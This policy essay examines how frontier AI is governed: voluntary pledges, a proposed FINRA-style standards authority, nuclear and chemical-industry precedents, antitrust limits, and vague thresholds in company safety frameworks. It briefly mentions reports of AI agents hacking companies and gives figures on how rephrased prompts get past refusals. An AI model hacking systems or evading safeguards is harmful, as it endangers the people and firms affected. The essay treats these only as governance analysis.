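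The administration's dislike of regulation could explain both the pledge and the lack of a law, even though the pledge appears to have displaced one. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, and that any bill will have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation. The veto would be an obstacle even without the pledge. There would be better evidence that the pledge delayed regulation if legislators had dropped a bill because the companies had promised enough.

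Voluntary pledges have not satisfied some legislators. California passed its law two years after the White House pledges. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI treated recent reports of AI agents hacking companies as a "warning shot". Pledges have therefore not prevented state legislation, although they may have slowed federal legislation.

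A reader of Wildeford's essay worried that pledges may lull people into a false sense of safety and so do more harm than good. This is a serious problem for his defence, which depends on the public and the government continuing to watch companies. If a pledge reassures people enough that they stop watching, the company loses one of its main reasons to keep it.

Wildeford answers part of the worry by pointing out that AI companies and their customers are already subject to law. After a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden in calls to New Hampshire voters, the US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on automated calls, and the provider that carried the calls paid $1 million. Such cases show that authorities can use old laws against new kinds of misuse once there is a victim and a known culprit. Those laws are less useful for deciding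 whether a developer should release a model that has not harmed anyone yet.

He also qualifies his defence. Aviation had decades to turn voluntary practice into regulation, while AI systems have gone from random guessing to superhuman performance on some tasks within two or three years. Governments may therefore have to legislate earlier than they normally would and accept that some rules will be worse as a result.

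Londoño wants a statute for a different reason. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he describes the White House's response when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models. Although the executive order had presented federal testing as voluntary, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Londoño calls the result a licensing system in disguise, and argues that without a clear law, companies are exposed to whatever power an administration chooses to use. He wants Congress to confine regulation to significant risks, limit the regulators, and leave room for the industry to develop its own practices.

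The developers have also called for regulation. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the recent positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds varied proposals that lack clear rules. A company can sincerely support regulation in such general terms and still oppose every bill that reaches a vote.

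## The case for self-regulation by a body that can enforce its rules

Others want the AI industry to write its own common practices and pay for a body to enforce them. They agree with critics that a promise without a penalty is weak, but they think developers know far more than legislators about testing AI models. This can work only if companies find it hard to stay outside the body and lose something when they break its rules. American stockbrokers have worked under such a body for decades, and in 2026 several AI companies set out to create a similar one.

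### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put forward the best-known version of the idea on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called on the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers. The body would choose benchmarks and decide which scores make a model a frontier model. A company with such a model would submit it for review up to 30 days before release, and testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for signs of deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

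Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could tune a model to pass. It would revise the tests often, perhaps every quarter. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

A body like this could bring a testing practice close to global recognition, at least for models sold in America. Every frontier developer would face the same tests, outsiders would run them, and someone would keep them up to date. But this depends on testing changing from voluntary to compulsory, and Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were ready.

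The proposal was popular with people who rarely agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its supporters. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed anything like a licence for AI models, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already called for a federal agency that could block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

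### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes rules for brokers, licenses the people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. A trade association could do much of this too, but FINRA differs in having legal backing.

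In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would police their own members, supervised by the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since 1983 the law has required almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to one, which today means the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A firm that dislikes the rules therefore can't leave and keep trading for the public. FINRA inspects each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can demand records and testimony. It can also fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar an individual from the business for life.

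The SEC in turn oversees FINRA. It approves most new FINRA rules, and a firm that FINRA has punished can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private organisation to put a firm out of business without a public agency making the final decision.

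Even with all these powers, FINRA has many critics. Kahn reports that its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars occasionally than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", but in the first year it labelled none. The consultancy SLCG, working from public records, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. FINRA's total is strikingly low, even though SLCG has some interest in finding bad brokers because it advises law firms in securities disputes.

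FINRA's funding may explain some of this leniency, because the firms it punishes also fund it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they note that FINRA reserves a majority of its board for public members, but that those members' own conflicts of interest remain a concern. For an AI body, they would therefore let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but have only neutral funders pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

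### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called in mid-September 2026 for companies to coordinate on testing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

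Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, which had earlier considered putting such a body under the SEC. The authority had not publicly launched by early December 2026.

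Some companies whose membership would matter are hostile to the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against it (Hadas Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026). Meta signed the White House pact on independent audits later that month, so it probably doesn't object to every kind of outside check. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Gomez as saying that everyone agrees AI needs guardrails, and that the dispute is over "who writes them".

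The planned authority would be organised like FINRA but lack most of its power. No statute backs it, no agency oversees it, and no law would require developers to join. Its founders have not said what would happen to a member that failed a test or hid an incident. It is most likely to resemble FINRA in conducting examinations, through the auditors it certifies. But FINRA's examiners have a right to a broker's records, whereas Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers today give evaluators access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

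A body with voluntary membership also struggles to attract the lax developers it most needs, because stricter rules give them more reason to stay out. Rules weak enough to keep everyone in will add little to what companies already do. Insurers, large customers or government buyers could solve this problem by insisting on the authority's certificate, so that a developer would lose business by refusing to join. The American nuclear industry shows how this can work.

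### Peer inspection in nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year, and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO's early years, attributes this to the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry.

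INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies, who can recognise a well-run control room and know where to look for problems in a badly run one. They watch the staff work for about two weeks and then grade the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but when the industry's chief executives meet, it tells them how everyone did, which embarrasses whoever did worst. The industry's mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so poor grades also cost companies money.

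The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can fine or close a plant, backs up this system. In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure worked only after the commission had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years and got little response. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment of their managers, and the company's top executives left.

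American reactors became much more reliable under this arrangement. According to the industry's figures, the average reactor shut down automatically and unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980, and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. But it's hard to say how much INPO contributed. The federal regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Because every company joined at about the same time, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Peer inspection has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

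In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) conclude from incident statistics, case histories and expert assessments that industry groups have been key to improving safety in both nuclear power and aviation. They draw four lessons from each industry and turn them into recommendations for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, which fits the history of both industries, as each had a strong regulator throughout.

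Aviation also shows a drawback of having the same body collect incident reports and punish people. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. NASA has no power to punish them, and pilots would probably tell it less if it could take away their licences. The FAA, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Airlines and the FAA later built a joint safety team that studies such information and agrees on remedies. The FAA credits this team's work with helping to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The planned AI authority would set rules for incident reports. Its supporters also want it to penalise members, in which case it may need to keep the two jobs separate.

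### The chemical industry's programme without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and talking to neighbours. Every member had to sign up, but the programme at first had no outside inspectors, and the association did not expel companies that did not follow the codes.

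Many chemical companies stayed out of the association, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they cannot do for nuclear power. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 American plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American plants have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government each year. King and Lenox weighted these releases by how poisonous each chemical is, and judged each plant against an estimate of what a plant of its size and line of business would normally emit. They then tested whether members improved faster than non-members once the programme had begun.

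King and Lenox found no evidence that Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, sped up its members' environmental improvement, and some of their estimates had members improving more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others of their type to begin with. One would expect this if membership improved a company's reputation without demanding much of it, since the companies with the worst records had the most to gain. Emissions were falling across the industry, so the association could truthfully have pointed to its members' progress, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably hadn't caused it.

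The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did were larger and better known. King and Lenox tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections can only partly solve the problem. Later work on plants' emissions by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found even less favourable results for members.

However, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion harms the plant's owner as well as everybody else, whereas a company can save money by polluting. If so, a programme without sanctions can help companies do things that are already in their interest, such as preventing explosions at their own plants. For AI developers, those things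 would include basic protection of model weights but not a long delay before release.

The chemical association later made outside certification compulsory for its members. The programme that King and Lenox studied looks more like the Seoul commitments than like FINRA, so their result is stronger evidence against pledges than against self-regulation with enforceable rules.

### How far the precedents carry over

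AI governance researchers often borrow from nuclear power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how they treat its regulators, liability rules and accident reports as possible blueprints. Enthusiasm for copying the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US industry's self-regulatory body, makes the features behind its success seem more common than they are.

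Nuclear companies shared a reputation, because the public didn't distinguish much between reactors, and they also shared the cost of accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Part of that insurance comes from a pool that every operator must pay into after a serious accident, even one at another operator's plant, whereas AI developers don't have to pay for each other's disasters.

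AI companies do suffer from each other's troubles to some extent. After the government's export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models in June 2026, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, according to Axios. That risk was shared, but it came from the administration's reaction to what the models could do, before anyone had had an accident. A smaller failure at one company could even help its competitors, because a business that loses faith in one chatbot can switch to another within days. When one utility's reactor shut down in 1980, its customers had no other electricity company to turn to.

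This difference also affects inspection. Most American utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own region, so an engineer from one company could study another's control room without learning anything that would win customers. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside OpenAI before a release would learn much that could help Google compete. The AI authority would therefore probably have to rely on outside auditors, who would know less about the newest models than the developers' own staff.

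The small number of companies is more encouraging, because members of a small group notice quickly if one of them stops cooperating. About a dozen developers had published a safety framework by the end of 2025, compared with the 1,500 chemical companies that King and Lenox studied and the more than 3,000 brokerages that FINRA oversees. But a small body can't easily punish its members. FINRA loses little income when it expels a brokerage, while an AI authority that expelled OpenAI would lose one of its three founders and probably much of its budget.

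Nuclear inspectors could count unplanned shutdowns, and chemical plants had to report their emissions by weight. For AI, Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", because models outgrow the benchmarks and change between measurements. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) agrees that there is more dispute over what an AI evaluation should measure than over what makes an aircraft airworthy. Without an agreed measure, a company that fails can blame the test, and the body will struggle to justify a large fine. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the body begin by certifying how companies test and monitor their models, without declaring any particular model safe. INPO's teams also judge how people work. Certifying procedures seems the most practical way to start, although a company could follow a good procedure and still release a dangerous model.

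Unlike American nuclear utilities, AI developers have to worry about losing customers to Chinese competitors. Within days of Hassabis's essay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that Kahn describes as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If passing the tests became a condition of sale in America, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to pass them too, and other countries might rely on the results, as many now rely on American decisions about medicines. But a purely voluntary authority would give Moonshot no reason to submit to it, and even a compulsory one would not reach a model that a foreign government built for its own army. Nguyen and colleagues expect American allies to be wary of an industry-funded American body, and propose reserving seats for them from the start.

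### What competition law allows

Under American antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to hold back a product is suspect, even if they have a good reason. In the leading case, a professional society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that safety did not justify suppressing competition, because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. AI companies that agreed to delay their models would have to explain how their agreement differed from the engineers' rule.

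In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Public calls for a slowdown don't prove an agreement, and companies may slow down for the same reason without coordinating. But the threat of such suits is enough to make company lawyers nervous about joint meetings.

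Joint delays carry the most risk under competition law, and setting common tests is much safer. Courts usually judge joint standards under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies already have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Since 2004, a federal law has also limited the damages a standards body can face if it has told the authorities what it is doing, but the companies taking part don't get the same protection. Competition law thus leaves the most room for shared test formats, which need little enforcement anyway.

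AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrower exemption to the annual defence bill, as Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

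Specialists are less hostile to cooperation but don't like exemptions either. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts, most opposed a formal exemption and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One of them, quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), suggested that the Justice Department could promptly review specific plans and say whether it would challenge them. The same expert warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify standards that shut out competitors. In 1980, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court later let a plastic manufacturer's verdict against them stand. Cohere raised the same worry when it complained about a cartel, as three of its larger competitors are designing the proposed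 body.

Guidance would help the planned authority write standards, but punishing companies carries more legal risk. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for making its members cut their telephone lines to two dealers in Texas without giving the dealers a hearing. The exchange had a federal law behind it, but nothing in that law justified denying them one. An AI authority without a statute would be more legally vulnerable if it told cloud providers or customers to stop doing business with a developer that had failed its tests. Its founders could reduce the risk by providing fair hearings and an independent appeal, or by limiting the penalty to withdrawing a certificate. To get anything like FINRA's power to shut a company out of the market, they would probably need the federal backing they failed to secure.

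## Whether vague terms let developers read the same promise differently

Before anyone can penalise a developer for breaking a promise, they have to show that the developer broke it, and how hard that is depends partly on the wording. A term is vague if it leaves open which conduct would satisfy it. If a commitment has enough vague terms, companies can sign the same sentence, behave quite differently and all keep their word. The Seoul commitments of 2024 are a good test of whether this happens, because twenty companies have signed them.

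The Seoul text is clear that companies should publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, and anyone could see which ones had done so. It is much less clear about what a framework has to contain.

### Five kinds of loose wording

Some of the vagueness comes from words of degree. The signatories promise to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", but the text in AGORA doesn't define "severe" or "intolerable" by a number of deaths or a level of probability. Each company is asked to supply its own examples. Two companies could therefore both set thresholds, one at any measurable rise in the chance of an attack that kills a hundred people and the other at a pandemic.

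The signatories also promise to implement "current best practices related to frontier AI safety". Eight are listed, largely repeating the White House promises of 2023, but the word "including" before the list means that it is incomplete, and no other document completes it. One developer might stop at the eight items, while a more cautious one might conclude that it should also run long trials with human volunteers because a competitor does. The promise is also somewhat circular, since a best practice is whatever practitioners widely accept, and the signatories are most of the practitioners. If they all tested their models for only a week, a week would arguably be the best practice.

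Other promises commit companies only to making an effort, such as to "work toward information sharing", invest in cybersecurity and prioritise research on societal risks. A company that tells its rivals about every serious flaw within days is working toward information sharing, but so is one that sends someone to a quarterly industry meeting and never discloses anything. Because the promise has no deadline, a critic could prove a breach only by showing that a company had made no effort at all.

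Companies also promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under this wording, one developer could publish its test scores, the number of testers and the hours they spent, while another could publish only its conclusion that its model was safe, arguing that the details would help competitors or terrorists. Outsiders can't judge whether publishing the details would have done disproportionate harm without seeing what the company withheld.

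Finally, the text usually doesn't specify who makes the judgements it calls for, such as whether a risk is intolerable. The law firm Freshfields thinks the company itself decides this, which fits a later promise to continue only if "they assess" that the remaining risk is below the threshold. Under this wording, a company could give an outside panel a veto or leave the decision to the executive who wants to launch the product. The signatories must also explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so a company can keep this promise by admitting that they aren't. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, three of them about outside evaluators or governments.

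One sentence near the end of the text leaves less room for interpretation: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Readers can check the companies' own thresholds against this standard.

### One threshold in five frameworks

If the companies agree on any threshold, it is probably the one for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold, based on discussions among the Forum's members and biosafety experts.

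Five of the Seoul signatories have revised their frameworks in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, gives the company's High level a second name, Tier 2, and keeps its definition. The others are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026). The table compares the five companies' lowest main thresholds for biological weapons, several of which also cover chemical weapons.

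| Company | What the model can do | Baseline | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated | Written analysis in a risk report, with no fixed test | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Give novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 | Test scores set in advance, then a "holistic judgment" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
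| Google DeepMind | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | Early-warning tests and expert assessment | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Meta | "Substantially contribute" to a small group of low or moderate skill acquiring the necessary abilities | No general-purpose AI | Tests, compared with experts' performance where possible | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
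| xAI | No threshold stated | Not stated | Benchmarks and other tests, then an "overall judgment" | Nobody named |

The companies partly agree. Four of the five worry about much the same event, in which AI lets people make a biological weapon who otherwise couldn't. Three of the baselines, which compare a model with the AI tools of 2021, with no generative AI or with no general-purpose AI, should also give similar answers, because the tools of 2021 were of little use to a would-be attacker.

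The companies differ more on who the attacker is. OpenAI describes a novice with a basic *relevant* technical background, while Anthropic's example of an attacker's background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, which would include a civil engineer. Google DeepMind classifies attackers by their resources, so a trained virologist with little money could count for Google DeepMind but not as one of OpenAI's novices. The thresholds also differ on what the model must help the attacker do. A model that helped someone grow a pathogen but not spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold, which is about creating a threat, but Anthropic could argue that its own threshold requires help with both creating and deploying the weapon.

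Developers differ most on how much harm counts as severe or catastrophic. Google DeepMind has a lower tier for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm" and a main threshold for severe harm, but its glossary defines neither adjective. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. California's law sets a far lower threshold. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quotes the law's definition, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California's law but possibly not under Anthropic's policy. Anthropic addresses the legal definition in a separate document, so its policy's wording doesn't exempt it from the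 law. Still, a reader who sees "catastrophic" in both the policy and the law could easily think it means the same thing.

A hypothetical trial shows how much the meaning of a promise can depend on its adverbs. Suppose three groups of 100 biology graduates attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires the same skills as making a weapon. Ten succeed using only the tools of 2021, 30 succeed with the developer's new model, and 28 succeed with a competitor's model that is already on sale.

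The new model tripled the success rate, which sounds "significant", "meaningful" and "substantial". But 70 of the 100 still failed, and a developer could argue that a real weapon would be harder than the task. None of the five companies says in its framework how large an increase would be enough.

The companies' rules also treat the competitor's model differently. OpenAI's threshold compares the new model with the tools available in 2021, regardless of what others have released since. Google DeepMind also uses a baseline without generative AI, but when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that similar models are available with few safeguards. Compared with the competitor's model, the new model adds only 2 successes per 100 people. Anthropic also allows this kind of argument, but if it plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term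 Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. The same results could therefore lead to an ordinary internal sign-off at one company and a board decision at another.

xAI is the odd one out. In its 2025 framework, the company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The June 2026 version drops that number. It explains that xAI will "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", in a sentence that also appears word for word in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's has three tiers for biological and chemical threats, with a description and examples for each. xAI's has none. It is hard to see how an outsider could assess whether xAI had breached a threshold, as the Seoul text requires. Even so, xAI could answer that it applies acceptance criteria to every risk and that the signatories never promised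 to publish a number.

### External red-teaming

Every Seoul signatory also promised red-teaming by outsiders, but the five frameworks give those outsiders quite different roles.

OpenAI lists red-teaming by human experts and evaluations by third parties among the evidence it considers when a model may have reached a threshold. Meta conducts red-teaming once a model does well enough on relevant tests, with outside experts "when appropriate". Google DeepMind tests safeguards partly through red-teaming, without saying who does it. xAI uses "human expert red-teaming" but doesn't say whether the experts work for xAI. xAI's 2025 framework mentioned that external red teams might receive unredacted versions of the company's safety information.

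Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, but its most detailed rules are for reviewers of its risk reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. These conditions are stricter than most companies set, but the reviewers examine Anthropic's account of its models rather than a model itself, as red-teamers do. The review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and its public version leaves out important information.

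Two companies could both truthfully report external red-teaming after running very different tests. One could hire three chemists to question its finished chatbot for two days. The other could give a research institute two months with a version that has no safeguards, and let the institute publish whatever it finds. Meta has promised to disclose how much time and access its evaluators get, which would at least let readers tell such tests apart.

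### How loose wording protects a signatory

Suppose a company gets the trial results above and releases its model without extra safeguards. To show that the company broke its promise, a critic has to argue that an increase from 10 successes to 30 is "meaningful" on any fair reading. If the company had promised to act on any increase of more than 10 successes per 100 people, the results alone would show the breach. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, whether the promise concerns thresholds or safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 revision, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for protections against misuse.

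Vague wording also lets companies sign without agreeing. When the Seoul commitments came out, Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had no common, precise definition of the thresholds. Governments knew about this gap, and at the same summit 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government. Two years later, the five companies still use their own. If the Seoul text had included a numerical threshold, companies with different views would have had to argue about it, and some would probably have refused to sign. Because the companies all signed the same words, readers may not notice that "below the threshold" can mean different things at different companies.

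Companies, governments and other organisations published similar ethical principles for AI in the late 2010s but interpreted them differently. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 such documents. No principle appeared in all of them, but five appeared in more than half: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Some documents used transparency to mean explaining how a system reached a decision, while others used it to mean disclosing what data the system used. Some organisations wanted transparency to prevent harm, and others wanted it to win the public's trust. Fairness could mean removing bias from a system or giving more people access to AI. The documents also differed on who had to act on the principles and how.

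The comparison is informative but inexact. The ethics documents had different authors who happened to choose the same words, whereas the AI companies signed a single text. "Fairness" is also a much broader idea than helping someone make a biological weapon. Since Jobin, Ienca and Vayena studied only documents, they couldn't tell whether organisations that defined a principle differently also behaved differently.

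Companies' practices may differ for reasons other than vague wording. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may disagree about which attackers are most dangerous, in which case precise wording would have revealed the disagreement without resolving it. The vagueness does explain how two companies that disagree can both be keeping the same promise.

### The case for leaving terms open

A company can't write a precise test for a danger that nobody has seen yet. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says these frameworks face the unique challenge of preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. If the companies at Seoul had waited for scientists to agree on a numerical threshold, they might not have made their commitments yet.

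Anthropic's experience lends this some support. Its first policy, from 2023, required the company to spend 1% of a model's computing power on drawing out its abilities during tests, and to keep a sixfold safety margin. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements, because specific methods could become outdated and the science wasn't mature enough to say how large the margin should be. More recently it has tried to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, revising the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These are believable reasons for avoiding numbers, but a company that just wanted more freedom would also have made the 2024 change. Anthropic also concedes a drawback of flexibility, which is that developers may have very different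 views of what good risk assessment is.

A numerical limit can also make a model seem safer than it is. xAI's old limit was precise, but an attacker whose question is refused can rephrase it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, and we can't tell which from the limit. Outsiders also couldn't check whether xAI met the limit, because it used an internal set of questions.

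Meta's current framework gives a numerical example. Before release, a model that has crossed Meta's threshold should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in BioTIER, a published test of biological misuse, and at least 40% when the tester uses typical tricks for getting around safeguards. Outsiders could check a score like this more easily than a promise to refuse "reliably". But a precise promise can still be weak, since a model could meet Meta's example and give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions from someone using those tricks.

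Lawyers have long argued about how precise a law should be. A speed limit is a *rule*, so drivers know in advance exactly what they may do. A duty to drive with reasonable care is what lawyers call a *standard* (not the kind that standards organisations write), because its content becomes clear only when a court applies it to an actual accident. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a rule takes more work to write than a standard but less work each time somebody has to follow or apply it. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up constantly, as it does on a road.

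By this reasoning, a loose test suits frontier AI quite well. There are few frontier developers, they release major models a few times a year, and each new model has abilities the last one lacked. A detailed rule for one generation of models could take a lot of effort to write and soon be obsolete. But Kaplow assumes that a court will eventually decide what the standard requires.

### Who decides what the words mean

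Courts make vague words more precise. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the forecast, and few tug companies supplied one then. A federal appeals court ruled in 1932 that the tugs were unfit for the voyage anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. After that, tug owners had a much better idea of what the law expected. The ruling also shows that an outside judge can hold an industry to a higher standard than its usual practice. The Seoul signatories can't do this for themselves, since they promised to follow current best practices and those practices are largely their own.

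Courts can also make a vague standard too precise. In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled that reasonable care required a driver who couldn't be sure whether a train was coming to stop at the crossing and, if necessary, get out and look. The Court loosened this rule seven years later because a train could arrive in the time it took the driver to look and climb back in. A legal system can correct a bad rule in this way as long as new cases keep coming.

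Voluntary commitments have no equivalent of these courts. Anthropic, for instance, leaves "judgment calls on policy interpretation" to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is a named person, but works for the company and helps make the decisions under review. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right conclusions. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly says that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

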